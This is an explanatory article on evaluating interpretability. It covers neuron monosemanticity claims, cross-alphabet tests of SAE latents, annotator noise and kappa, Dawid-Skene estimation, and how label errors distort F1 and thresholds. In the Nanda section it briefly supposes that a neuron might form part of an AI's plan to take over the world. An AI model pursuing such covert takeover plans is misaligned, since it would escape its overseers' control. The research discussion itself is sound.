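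The newsletter Hyperdimensional illustrates the idea with an invented neuron that fires for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and ceramic tiles. These all come from Italy, though the list looks random at first. An imaginative person can find a link between almost any set of items, so the label "made in Italy" could be wrong. If it is right, the neuron should also fire for Italian products that nobody had in mind when they proposed it, and not for a Japanese sports car.

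#### The criterion and the figures

A neuron in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, multiplies two numbers, so its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Each of these two ends, called poles, can respond to something different. In a preliminary audit of the model, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

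Cammarata's criterion is that a neuron has one main function, though it may also have minor related ones. The three categories add up to roughly 100%, with none for poles that have two unrelated functions. Such a pole would presumably count as unexplained until someone found a connection between its functions. This fits Cammarata's view that calling a neuron polysemantic (having several unrelated responses) often reveals more about the observer than about the neuron, but it also makes it hard for any pole to count as evidence against that view.

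Many people compared the 90% with a figure of about 2% from a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* puts the earlier figure at 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL and reports that Cammarata has now examined a sample from the same model.

| Year of assessment | Model | Units assessed | Criterion | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
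| 2023 | GPT-2 XL | Neurons (307,200 in the model) | The project's most generous measure | 1.7% |
| 2026 | GPT-2 XL | 500 random neurons | One main meaning | About 70% |
| 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles | One main job | About 90% |

The headline comparison changes the model, the unit and the criterion at once. Counting poles makes a high figure easier to reach because a neuron with two unrelated functions, one at each pole, counts as two successes. If 90% of poles pass and a neuron's two poles pass or fail independently, both poles pass in only 81% of neurons, and some of those neurons will still have two unrelated functions.

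The tools also changed, since the 2023 project relied on descriptions by a language model of that time and Cammarata worked on the new sample with much more recent AI tools. HeadTopics notes that the Qwen figures depend on the choice of thresholds.

The two GPT-2 XL figures are the closest to a fair comparison because the neurons belong to the same model. Sampling error can't explain the difference, since a random sample of 500 puts the share within about 4 percentage points of 70%. But the rise could come from better descriptions, a looser criterion, or both. Applying the 2023 criterion to the new descriptions of those 500 neurons would separate the two explanations.

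Another result in the essay avoids some of these problems. Cammarata reports that almost no neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret when researchers first studied it. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% were easy to interpret. This is evidence that architecture affects how neurons behave, although the result again depends on what he counts as easy to interpret.

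#### Nanda's objection and the replies

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". IBTimes UK reports that he criticized the essay for defining a single-meaning neuron too loosely and said that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

Nanda also doubts that correctly describing part of a neuron's behaviour guarantees a complete description. Hindustan Times illustrates this with a neuron for pointed objects that could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks. The label "pointed object" could be correct every time the neuron fires and still omit its most important use. This objection would apply even if everyone accepted a stricter criterion.

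Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the InceptionV1 neuron does detect cats and cars, which have the V shape in common. Cammarata thus concedes that both descriptions are true, so the disagreement is about which one should count as the neuron's meaning.

The essay also gives a more radical answer. In a passage quoted by Hyperdimensional, Cammarata writes that "monosemanticity is almost the wrong question" and that it is better to ask what a neuron lets through and what it keeps out. On this view, a neuron's meaning is its role in the computation. Labels on the input can't fully capture that role, because two neurons can fire on the same tokens and affect later layers differently.

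A technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed on 10 November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues ask what computational role a neuron plays, rather than whether it is polysemantic. They identify the small circuits in which a neuron takes part, group similar circuits into modes, and sort neurons by whether they have one mode, mostly one, or several. They conclude that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely. All five authors, including Cammarata, are from Goodfire.

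This partly answers Nanda's complaint, because a person no longer has to judge informally whether two responses are related. But someone still has to decide how similar two circuits must be to belong to the same mode, and how rare a second mode can be and still count. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that also has a rare tornado mode. In text that seldom mentions tornadoes, the neuron could easily appear to have only one mode.

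They also use random directions, which are arbitrary combinations of neurons, as a baseline. This helps detect a loose criterion. If random directions met the criterion as often as neurons did, meeting it would reveal little about neurons in particular.

The paper also found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model, which runs only some of its parts on each token, raised the loss by only 2.9% (recounted by testingthewaters, 2026, in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*). That supports describing a neuron by its strong activations alone. But the loss is an average over a lot of text, so a small rise could hide a large effect on a few unusual inputs. testingthewaters points out that one of the original reasons for interpretability research was to anticipate how models behave in unexpected situations, where rare modes and weak activations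 may matter most.

Even if Nanda is right about the examples, they wouldn't necessarily show that the older explanation, superposition, is correct. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* gives three other ways for a neuron to have several meanings: features in perpendicular directions that don't line up with neurons, features represented nonlinearly, and compositional representations that don't consist of features. How many concepts a neuron's definition includes is a separate question from why they share the neuron.

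### When a description names a meaning but the latent also tracks form

A definition also has to settle whether a concept stays the same in another language or alphabet. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this with Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. A fixed rule converts one alphabet into the other without loss, so the two versions of a sentence have the same language, wording and meaning.

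Karne used 300 professionally translated sentences from news, children's and travel texts, each in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. Each version had a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length for comparison, making 3,600 texts. Native speakers checked the paraphrases and corrected nearly 30% of the Serbian ones, mostly by changing a few words.

The main model was Gemma-3-27B, with publicly available SAEs of 16,384 latents each. For every pair of texts, Karne divided the number of latents that fired on both by the number that fired on at least one. This ratio is 1 if the same latents fire on both texts and 0 if none are shared.

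| What differs between the two texts | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Alphabet only (Serbian) | 0.73 |
| Wording only (English) | 0.63 |
| Language only (Serbian and Russian) | 0.50 |
| Alphabet, language and wording (English and Russian) | 0.39 |
| Meaning as well (unrelated English and Russian sentences) | 0.13 |

An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase activate far more of the same latents than unrelated sentences do. Since the two share only their meaning, many latents seem to respond to meaning. Changing only the alphabet made the least difference to which latents activated.

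Karne then examined whether individual latents matched their descriptions. The study selected latents that fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase of a sentence, and took their descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public directory of descriptions written by language models. It kept only descriptions of content, such as "Olympic athletes", and discarded those that described a language or a surface form. It counted a miss when a latent did not fire on another version of the same sentence.

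| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic | Cyrillic misses ÷ Latin misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

At layer 53, latents missed Serbian about four times as often as reworded English. Karne had chosen the latents for firing on English and Russian. This selection exaggerates the difference, so Karne treats the size of the gap between languages as an upper bound.

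The gap between the two alphabets doesn't have this problem, since the selection used neither form of Serbian. The gap was negligible at layer 16 but clear at layer 53, where the 95% confidence interval for the ratio ran from 1.23 to 1.48. A difference in meaning can't explain it. For example, one latent described as "Olympic athletes" fired on three versions of a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier, but not on the Serbian Cyrillic one. The descriptions probably don't explain it either, since two different language models wrote them and the ratios were almost identical.

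Karne suggests that latents respond most reliably to the forms a model saw most often in training. English accounts for roughly 40% to 45% of web pages in a large public collection, Russian for 6% to 7%, and Serbian for less than 0.3%. Cyrillic is probably the rarer of Serbian's two alphabets. The order of the miss rates fits this explanation, but the study didn't test it directly. It also didn't check whether a more general latent fired in place of the missing one, in which case the model may have lost nothing.

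Karne recorded the latents only at the final token of each sentence, so a latent that fired on "skier" in the middle of a Serbian sentence but stopped firing before the end would count as a miss. A benchmark with labels for whole sentences could count the same latent as a success. Some of the misses may therefore reflect where in the sentence a latent fires rather than a failure to detect the concept.

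An English-only benchmark can't distinguish a latent for Olympic athletes from a latent for Olympic athletes in English. A latent that never fired wrongly but had the miss rates measured at layer 53 would have an F1 of 0.96 on reworded English and 0.79 on Serbian Cyrillic. Researchers could keep the higher score by limiting both the definition and the description to English. If they want the description to cover the concept in any language, they need labels in other languages too. Karne proposes giving the language models that write descriptions examples from several languages, or flagging latents that respond inconsistently to equivalent texts, but hasn't yet tested either.

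## Annotator noise: where it comes from and how it is measured

Annotator noise occurs when an annotator assigns a label that differs from the one the definition gives when correctly applied. For example, if the definition of "word about dogs" requires a reference to the animal, marking the "dog" in "hot dog" is annotator noise. The same mark would be correct if the definition were based on the word alone.

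In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) attribute noisy labels to human mistakes, subjective disagreement and uneven expertise. Language models used as annotators also misread texts and instructions. The harm these errors do depends on which tokens they fall on as well as how many there are.

### How errors are distributed

The simplest assumption is that every label is equally likely to be flipped, whatever the text or the true label. Park and colleagues corrupted the labels of a bird-photograph dataset in this way, then trained a model to predict a bird's attributes, such as a grey back, and use them to predict its species. With 20% of the attribute labels flipped, the model's accuracy on species fell from 74% to 50%. Although the flips were spread evenly, accuracy stayed at 99% for most attributes but averaged 66% for a vulnerable minority, which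 Park and colleagues suspect were more ambiguous.

Flipping positive and negative labels at the same rate is a poor model of how people label rare features. If 100 of 10,000 tokens are French, a 10% flip rate removes 10 correct positives and adds 990 false ones, a pattern of errors that hardly any annotator would produce.

A more realistic model uses two rates. The false-label rate, α, is the share of true negatives that the annotator marks positive, and the missed-label rate, β, is the share of true positives that the annotator marks negative. A person skimming for French words might overlook many and almost never mark an English one, which means a high β and an α near zero. A program that looks words up in a French dictionary would have a low β and a higher α, because it would also mark the English words "pain" and "chat". If π is the feature's prevalence, the expected share of positive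 labels is

π(1 − β) + (1 − π)α.

With π = 1%, β = 50% and α = 0.5%, an annotator marks about 100 of the 10,000 tokens. That is almost exactly the true number of positive tokens, but about half of the marks are wrong.

Both rates are averages over easy and hard cases. Suppose a text has 100 French tokens, 80 in French sentences and 20 alone in English sentences, and an annotator finds all 80 but only half of the 20. The missed-label rate is 10% on this text, but it would be 50% on a text that contained only isolated French words. A rate measured on one collection of texts may therefore be very different from the rate on another.

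Annotators can also share errors. Two language models trained on mostly the same web pages may both mark "café" as French in an English sentence, even if the definition excludes borrowed words. Averaging over many annotators reduces independent errors but does not remove shared ones.

### Cohen's kappa

Researchers rarely know the correct labels, so they usually measure how well annotators agree with each other. For example, if two annotators each mark 150 of 10,000 tokens and 90 of those tokens are the same, each has marked 60% of the tokens the other marked.

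| | B marks the token | B does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A marks the token | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| A does not | 60 | 9,790 | 9,850 |
| Total | 150 | 9,850 | 10,000 |

They give the same label to 9,880 tokens, or 98.8%. That sounds excellent, but two people who each marked 150 tokens at random would agree almost as often, because both would leave nearly everything unmarked. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

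κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Each annotator marks 1.5% of the tokens, so

p_e = 0.015² + 0.985² = 0.970,

κ = (0.988 − 0.970) / (1 − 0.970) = 0.59,

using unrounded values. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. For a rare feature, kappa is close to the F1 of one annotator's labels scored against the other's, which here is 0.60.

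Like F1, kappa depends on prevalence. If two annotators err independently, each with a false positive rate α = 0.5% and a false negative rate β = 10%, their kappa is 0.84 when the feature is present in 10% of tokens, 0.58 when it is present in 1%, and 0.14 when it is present in 0.1%. A lower kappa for a rarer feature therefore doesn't imply that the annotators worked less carefully or that the definition was less clear.

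### Agreement between runs of one model

Kappa measures agreement between annotators, not whether their labels are correct. If both annotators in the example had misunderstood the definition in the same way, all 90 tokens they agreed on could be mislabeled. If they had also agreed on the other 60, kappa would be 1, but every positive label could still be wrong.

This problem is worse when both sets of labels come from the same annotator. In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, Mu and Chen (2026) trained SAEs on two medical language models that predict whether a patient will die within 30 days of leaving hospital. Some latents tracked artifacts of the paperwork, such as line breaks or the placeholders that conceal patients' identities. Mu and Chen wanted to remove these latents' contribution during training. To identify them, they gave Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from 2025,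 the ten passages on which each latent fired most strongly. The model described the latent, assigned it to one of seven categories, and labeled it as related or unrelated to mortality. They repeated this procedure for a total of three runs per latent.

Consistency across the three labeling runs was measured with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement among more than two sets of labels. Across 12 SAEs, kappa ranged from 0.75 to 0.81 for the artifact labels and from 0.71 to 0.75 for the mortality labels. All three runs gave the same artifact label to between 88% and 93% of latents.

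The figures were much lower for latents that at least one run had called an artifact. Mu and Chen removed a latent only if all three runs called it an artifact and unrelated to mortality, and only 44% to 51% of the flagged latents met this criterion. Much of the unanimity probably came from latents that no run flagged, just as unmarked tokens inflate raw agreement.

The three-vote rule is meant to avoid false labels, though it misses more artifacts. If each run had a false-positive rate (α) of 5% and a miss rate (β) of 10%, and the runs erred independently, the rule would cut α to about 0.01% and raise β to 27%. But all three runs used the same model, prompt and passages, so a misreading caused by any of these could recur each time. For example, the prompt mentioned that the medical model predicts mortality, and the labelling model judged 71% to 80% of latents to be related to mortality.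 It may have read "related" very broadly in every run, which a high kappa can't rule out.

Mu and Chen have indirect evidence that the labels carry information. In one configuration, blocking artifact latents improved mortality predictions, while blocking an equal number of mortality-related latents made them worse. This supports the labels as a group but doesn't show how many individual labels are wrong. They name labels from clinicians as a stronger test, which they have not yet run.

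### Screening definitions by cross-model kappa

Using models from different companies should make shared errors less likely. *Interpretable Discriminative Text Representations via Agreement and Label Disentanglement* (Wang, Xu and Yang, 2026) proposes using such models to test a feature's definition. Its features are properties of texts that help to classify them, such as whether a news item contains a final score. The paper makes no claim about what a model represents, but a benchmark for interpretability methods also needs definitions that different annotators apply in the same way.

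In one procedure, a Grok model proposes a feature and writes its definition. GPT-4o mini and a DeepSeek model then separately apply the definition to the same texts, and the feature is kept only if their agreement, measured by kappa, is at least 0.70. Some definitions are exact search patterns that a program can run. These automatically have a kappa of 1, so the threshold can only exclude features whose definitions require reading comprehension.

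#### The bound on noise

Wang and colleagues derive a limit on how noisy a surviving feature's labels can be. Suppose that both annotators mislabel any text with the same probability η, whether the feature is present or not, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so p_o = (1 − η)² + η². If the feature is present in half of the texts, chance agreement is 0.5, and the formula for kappa reduces to

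κ = (1 − 2η)².

At any other prevalence, the same η gives a lower kappa. Therefore

η ≤ (1 − √κ) / 2,

and a kappa of 0.70 limits each annotator's error rate to 8.2%.

This limit is less reassuring for rare features. At a prevalence of 1%, a kappa of 0.70 corresponds to an error rate of only about 0.4%. But in a sample of 10,000 items, that error rate produces about 40 false positives alongside 100 true positives, so nearly 30% of the positive labels are wrong.

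The limit also fails if annotators miss positives more often than they add false ones, which is likely for rare features. Two annotators who never label a negative example as positive but independently miss 29% of the positives have a kappa of 0.71 at a prevalence of 1%. Their definition would pass the screen, although their missed-label rate is more than three times the limit. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the limit requires symmetric errors.

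#### Evidence of shared errors

Wang and colleagues consider independence their most delicate assumption, and they tested it with 194 human annotators recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. At least three people applied each definition to the same 25 texts, which came from sarcasm detection and the recognition of science and technology news. For features that passed the screen, the average kappa between people was 0.69 for sarcasm and 0.68 for news. For features from an earlier method without such a screen, it was 0.27 for sarcasm and 0.45 for news. The screen therefore seems to favour definitions that people, too, can apply consistently.

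The averages include the search patterns. On the news task, five of the screened features required reading comprehension and had enough human ratings. For these five, average kappa was 0.75 between the two language models and 0.39 among the people. The models' kappa was higher for four of the five. Wang and colleagues see this as a sign that the models share blind spots.

Five features with 25 texts each are weak evidence, and careless human raters would produce a similar gap. The gap also disappeared for the earlier method's features on the news task (0.42 between models and 0.45 between people) and reversed on the sarcasm task (0.18 and 0.27). Even so, the five features are the kind that benchmark designers would most want language models to label, and a kappa of 0.75 between models didn't guarantee that people would apply the definitions in the same way.

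### Estimating error rates without knowing the truth

Kappa gives one number for a pair of annotators and doesn't identify who is wrong. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates each annotator's error rates separately, even if nobody knows any of the correct labels. It treats the true label of each token as unknown, gives every annotator their own α and β, and assumes that annotators err independently once the true label is fixed. The calculation alternates between two steps:

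1. Start with a provisional label for each token, such as the majority vote.
2. Treat these labels as correct, and estimate the prevalence and each annotator's α and β from them.
3. Use the estimates to compute the probability that each token is truly positive, giving more weight to votes from more reliable annotators.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, with the probabilities in place of the provisional labels, until the numbers stop changing.

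As an example of step 3, suppose three annotators each have a false-positive rate α of 1% and a false-negative rate β of 20%, and 1% of tokens are positive. If two annotators mark a token, the weight for it being positive is 0.01 × 0.8² × 0.2, and the weight for it being negative is 0.99 × 0.01² × 0.99. The first weight is 93% of the total, so the token has a 93% probability of being positive. If only one annotator marks it, that probability is 3%.

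The method can estimate error rates without knowing the true labels because independent errors leave a recognisable pattern in the votes. An annotator who often marks tokens where the feature is absent will often be the only one to mark them, while one who often misses the feature will often be the only one to leave a token unmarked. Three annotators can produce eight combinations of votes, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers. The model also has seven unknowns, which are the feature's prevalence and two error rates for each annotator. With two annotators there would be five unknowns and only three numbers, so the votes alone could not determine the rates. Even with three, the calculation has to assume that annotators do better than chance, since swapping "present" and "absent" throughout would fit the votes equally well.

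Shared errors break the method. Suppose 100 of 10,000 tokens are French, and a careful person marks exactly these. Two language models mark the same 100, but both also mark 50 borrowed words that the definition excludes. The votes then look like this:

| Person | Model A | Model B | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 100 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 50 |
| No | No | No | 9,850 |

The best-fitting solution, which reproduces the table exactly, has 150 French tokens, two models that never err, and a person who misses a third of the positives. The true explanation fits badly because two sets of 50 false labels among 9,900 negatives would overlap on less than one token on average if the models' errors were independent. Adding a third model that makes the same errors would strengthen the wrong conclusion. A small set of reliably labelled tokens could reveal the mistake if it included some borrowed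 words.

### Pooling ratings from a crowd

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, use a simpler version of Dawid and Skene's model, with a single error rate for all annotators and for both false positives and false negatives. To test how well short descriptions match neurons in image models, they needed labels for whether each picture contains the thing described. They estimated that labelling a full set of pictures for one description, with three paid raters per picture, would cost about $600.

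To measure the error rate directly, researchers had nine raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, label each of 300 pictures for five neurons with clear concepts, such as "lizard". The raters were wrong 13% of the time when checked against the dataset's own labels. That figure includes any mistakes in the dataset's labels, but the error rate may be higher for harder concepts, since the researchers deliberately chose unambiguous ones.

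An error rate of 13% overwhelms a rare concept. If 100 of 10,000 pictures contain a lizard, one rater would correctly mark about 87 and wrongly mark about 1,290. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore combine the ratings with a prior, an estimate of how likely the concept is before anyone looks at the picture. If k of m raters say yes,

P(present | ratings) = p(1 − η)^k η^(m−k) / [p(1 − η)^k η^(m−k) + (1 − p) η^k (1 − η)^(m−k)],

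where p is the prior and η is the error rate. With p = 1% and η = 13%, two yes votes out of two raise the probability only to 31%, whereas a majority vote would treat the picture as a certain positive. A third yes vote raises it to 75%.

The prior can also vary by picture, using a rough guess from SigLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image. If SigLIP puts the probability at 50%, two yes votes raise it to 98%. In the researchers' tests, pooling votes with this prior was more accurate for the same money than majority voting or pooling with a fixed prior.

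They also use SigLIP to choose which pictures to show, because a random sample would often contain no lizards. Their method samples more heavily from the pictures that should matter most to the result, chiefly those on which the neuron fires strongly and SigLIP detects the concept. It then weights each sampled picture to correct for its higher or lower chance of selection, so that the sample still represents the whole set. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, CVPR 2026 version) reports that this choice of inputs reduces the number needed by a factor of about 13. Pooling reduces the ratings needed per input by a factor of about 3, and the two together lower the cost by a factor of about 40.

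The 2025 version tested the method on neurons from two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16, and the conference version is also about vision networks. The savings may not carry over to tokens in a language model. Researchers would need a substitute for SigLIP there, and they would have to measure the raters' errors again.

The SigLIP prior can also put the same errors in the labels and in the descriptions being tested. In the 2025 comparison of five ways to write descriptions, the winning method had learned its descriptions from SigLIP's guesses. If SigLIP mistakes some object for a lizard, the description and the pooled labels could both contain that mistake. Oikarinen and colleagues also reported results with the fixed prior. The same method still came first on both models, but on ViT-B-16 its lead over the runner-up shrank from 0.052 to 0.028 in average correlation, with standard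 errors of about 0.02 on each score. The method was probably good in its own right, but the size of its lead depended on how the researchers cleaned the labels.

### Experts without an answer key

Careful experts might be expected to avoid most of the noise that crowds and small language models introduce. The evaluation of DECODE by Kim and colleagues provides some evidence on this. DECODE is a visual tool for finding out why the description of a latent fails. Three researchers with one to three years of experience in interpretability used it on an SAE with 16,384 latents, trained on Gemma-2-9B. They had to give each latent one of five diagnoses:

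- its descriptions are adequate;
- they miss a pattern of form, such as a shared prefix;
- they miss a pattern of context, such as a topic;
- the latent fires on examples with nothing in common;
- two latents divide one concept arbitrarily.

This is a harder task than marking whether a token is French, so the results don't provide an α or β for ordinary feature labels. The experts each spent about two hours diagnosing latents by hand. They reached a final diagnosis for 88, 85 and 106 latents respectively, or 233 different latents in total. Classifiers trained on each expert's decisions labelled the rest.

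Kim and colleagues had no correct diagnoses to compare these with, so they made a reference set for the 233 latents. One of them and the language model Claude Opus 4.8 labelled the latents independently, without seeing the experts' answers. The human author then read the model's reasons and made the final decision. This took about eight hours, more time per latent than the experts had.

Against this reference, the experts' labels had macro-F1 scores of 0.60, 0.65 and 0.63. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the five diagnoses, so rare diagnoses count as much as common ones. Of the 233 latents, only 16 had descriptions that missed a pattern of form and only 11 had descriptions that missed a pattern of context, so a few labels could change the score considerably. The classifiers' labels scored much lower, from 0.23 to 0.29. Each classifier had learned from one expert's labels for a small number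 of often ambiguous latents, then labelled thousands of others.

Kappas between pairs of experts ranged from 0.48 to 0.66. Any two experts had diagnosed only 16 to 25 of the same latents by hand, so these values are rough if they were computed from that overlap. The experts differed mainly in how strictly they separated adequate descriptions from latents with no coherent pattern. That is partly a matter of definition, and Kim and colleagues recommend a shared codebook that records how such borderline cases were decided.

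Voting helped only a little. Among the 33 latents labelled by more than one expert, it changed 21 labels, for a net gain of nine correct ones. The three experts' combined labels had a macro-F1 of 0.62, about the same as each expert's own labels.

Kim and colleagues decline to call their reference set independent truth, because it reflects one author's interpretation of the categories. Errors in it could make the experts look less accurate than they were. But the author and the experts worked from the same machine-written descriptions and scores, so they could make the same mistakes, which would make the experts look more accurate. One expert read a summary of the descriptions before looking at the examples and later reversed three diagnoses as a result. The two who studied the examples first did not show this effect.

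## How label errors change F1 and the best threshold

Suppose 1% of the tokens in a text are French, and an annotator misses 10% of these and wrongly marks 1% of the others. Even a perfect detector would get an F1 of 0.62 against these labels.

The low score comes from the false labels, because the 1% applies to so many tokens. In a text of 10,000 tokens, 100 of them French, the annotator marks 90 French tokens and 99 others. The detector fires on all 100 French tokens, 90 of which are marked, so its measured precision is 0.90. Its measured recall is 90 out of 189, or 0.48, because the 99 false labels count as misses.

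### A formula for measured F1

The same reasoning works for any detector. Let r be its recall and s its firing rate, the share of all tokens on which it fires. Assume that among tokens with the same true label, the annotator's errors are independent of the detector's, so the annotator is no more likely to mislabel a token the detector gets wrong.

Correct detections then make up a share rπ of all tokens, and the annotator marks 1 − β of them. Wrong detections make up s − rπ, and the annotator marks α of them. The share of tokens that have both a firing and a mark is therefore

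(1 − β)rπ + α(s − rπ) = (1 − α − β)rπ + αs.

F1 is twice this overlap, divided by the sum of the detector's firings and the annotator's marks:

measured F1 = 2[(1 − α − β)rπ + αs] / [s + (1 − β)π + α(1 − π)].

If α and β are zero, this reduces to the true F1, 2rπ/(s + π). The table gives the measured F1 of a perfect detector at three levels of prevalence.

| Prevalence | Only missed labels (β = 10%) | Only false labels (α = 1%) | Both |
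|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

If an annotator's error rates are fixed, missed labels lower a perfect detector's F1 by the same amount at every prevalence. False positive labels lower it more as the feature gets rarer, because their number stays almost constant while the number of true positives shrinks, so an annotator whose labels are good enough for a common feature may be useless for a rare one.

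Label errors also make detectors harder to tell apart. The French detector that fires on 160 tokens, 90 of them French, has a true F1 of 0.69 and a measured F1 of 0.47. A perfect detector has a measured F1 of 0.62, so the gap between the two shrinks from 0.31 to 0.15. Dividing 0.47 by 0.62 doesn't recover the French detector's true F1, because the result is about 0.75.

As long as errors are independent, a perfect detector normally scores at least as high as any other detector, but this isn't true for extremely rare features. If 100 tokens in a million are French, the same annotator marks 90 of them and 9,999 tokens that aren't French. A perfect detector then has a measured F1 of 0.018, while a detector that fires on every token gets 0.020.

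### Detectors that share the annotator's errors

The ceiling doesn't apply when the detector and the annotator make the same mistakes. A detector that fires on exactly the 189 tokens the annotator marked has a measured F1 of 1. Its true F1 is 0.62, since it fires on 90 of the 100 French tokens and on 99 other tokens. This matches the earlier number because F1 stays the same when labels and firings are swapped.

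Measured F1 can be misleading even if only some of the detector's errors coincide with the annotator's. Suppose again that the French detector fires correctly on 90 tokens and wrongly on 70. With independent errors, the annotator marks about 81 of the correct detections and fewer than one of the wrong ones. If instead 28 of the 70 wrong detections coincide with false labels, the detector's measured F1 rises to just above the perfect detector's 0.62. If all 70 coincide, and the 90 correct detections are the same 90 that the annotator found, measured F1 rises to 0.92.

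This kind of overlap is likely when the annotator and the detector respond to the same misleading cue, such as a borrowed French word in an English sentence. It is especially likely with a probe, because a probe learns from labels. If the same annotator labels the training text and the test text, the probe can learn the annotator's systematic mistakes and be scored as correct for repeating them. It can't learn to repeat random slips on new text, because they follow no consistent pattern.

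An SAE is trained without labels, so unlike a probe, it can't learn the annotator's errors during training. Noisy labels could therefore exaggerate the advantage of probes over SAEs. They can't explain all of it, since probes also did far better on the chess labels, which a program computed without error.

### Why the best threshold moves

Researchers often try many thresholds and report the best F1. If they do this on noisy labels, they can choose the wrong threshold even when the annotator's errors are independent of the detector's.

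Suppose a detector sorts the 10,000 tokens into three bands by score. The last column shows the average number of tokens the annotator marks in each band, again with α = 1% and β = 10%.

| Score band | French | Not French | Marked by the annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 60 | 10 | 54.1 |
| Middle | 30 | 60 | 27.6 |
| Rest | 10 | 9,830 | 107.3 |

A high threshold counts only the top band as detections, and a lower one counts the top and middle bands.

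| Detections | F1 on true labels | F1 on noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| Top band | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Top and middle bands | 0.69 | 0.47 |

The high threshold gives a better F1 on the true labels, but scoring against the noisy labels reverses the order and widens the gap. Choosing the lower threshold reduces true F1 only slightly, but true precision falls from 0.86 to 0.56, so nearly half of the detections are wrong.

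#### Half the current F1

A simple rule explains the change. Suppose a detector has TP correct detections, and let D be the number of its detections plus the number of labelled positives, so that F1 = 2TP/D. Adding a band of n tokens, t of them positive, changes this to

new F1 = (2TP + 2t) / (D + n).

Adding a band raises F1 exactly when 2t/n is greater than the old F1, which means the band's precision, t/n, must be more than half the old F1.

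On the true labels, adding the middle band would lower F1 because the band's precision (0.33) is below half the top band's F1 (0.35). On the noisy labels, the middle band's precision is almost the same (0.31), but half the top band's F1 is only 0.21. Adding the middle band therefore looks worthwhile, mainly because the label noise lowers the top band's measured F1.

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved a general version of this rule. If a detector's scores are accurate probabilities, the best threshold is half the highest F1 it can achieve. The best threshold therefore never exceeds 0.5, and it depends on all the items in the batch. In one of their examples, an item with a probability of 0.1 counts as positive if every other item has a lower probability. If the others all have a probability of 0.5, the threshold is about one third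 and the same item counts as negative.

They also showed that a detector whose scores carry no information gets its best expected F1 by marking everything positive. This explains the odd result for extremely rare features, where false labels vastly outnumber true ones. A detector with independent errors can then predict little about the marks, so firing everywhere becomes the best strategy. Lipton and colleagues warn about this in their case study of tagging biomedical articles with 26,853 terms. If a classifier has lost the information it needs for rare terms, tuning its thresholds for F1 averaged over terms makes it assign those terms frequently.

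#### Missed and false labels pull in opposite directions

False labels lower the best threshold. With α = 1% and no missed labels, the top band alone has an F1 of 0.45, and adding the middle band raises it to 0.51. Nearly all the false labels fall outside both bands, so they hardly affect the middle band's precision. But they count as positives that the detector missed, which lowers the detector's F1 and therefore the precision a band needs to raise it.

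Missed labels raise the best threshold. Suppose the middle band holds 30 French tokens and only 50 others. On the true labels, adding the band now raises F1 from 0.71 to 0.72. If the annotator misses 30% of the French tokens in each band and adds no false labels, adding the middle band lowers F1 from 0.60 to 0.57. The missed labels cut the middle band's precision by 30%, from 0.38 to 0.26, but they cut the top band's F1 by only 15%, because its recall doesn't change.

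For a rare feature, false labels usually add more positives than missed labels remove. At a prevalence of 1%, a false-label rate (α) of 0.1% adds about as many positives as a missed-label rate (β) of 10% removes. If errors are independent and leave more tokens marked positive than truly are, the best threshold falls. For a feature present in half of all tokens, an α of 1% and a β of 10% would normally raise the best threshold.

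#### What survives

A wrong threshold is easier to repair than a wrong ranking. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves that any score that ranks examples in the order of their true probabilities can reach the best possible F1 with a suitable threshold. Noise with constant rates preserves this order, because a token with probability q of being French has probability α + (1 − α − β)q of carrying a mark, which rises with q as long as α + β is less than 1. A researcher who suspects that noise has shifted the threshold can therefore keep the detector and choose a new threshold on a smaller set of carefully checked labels.

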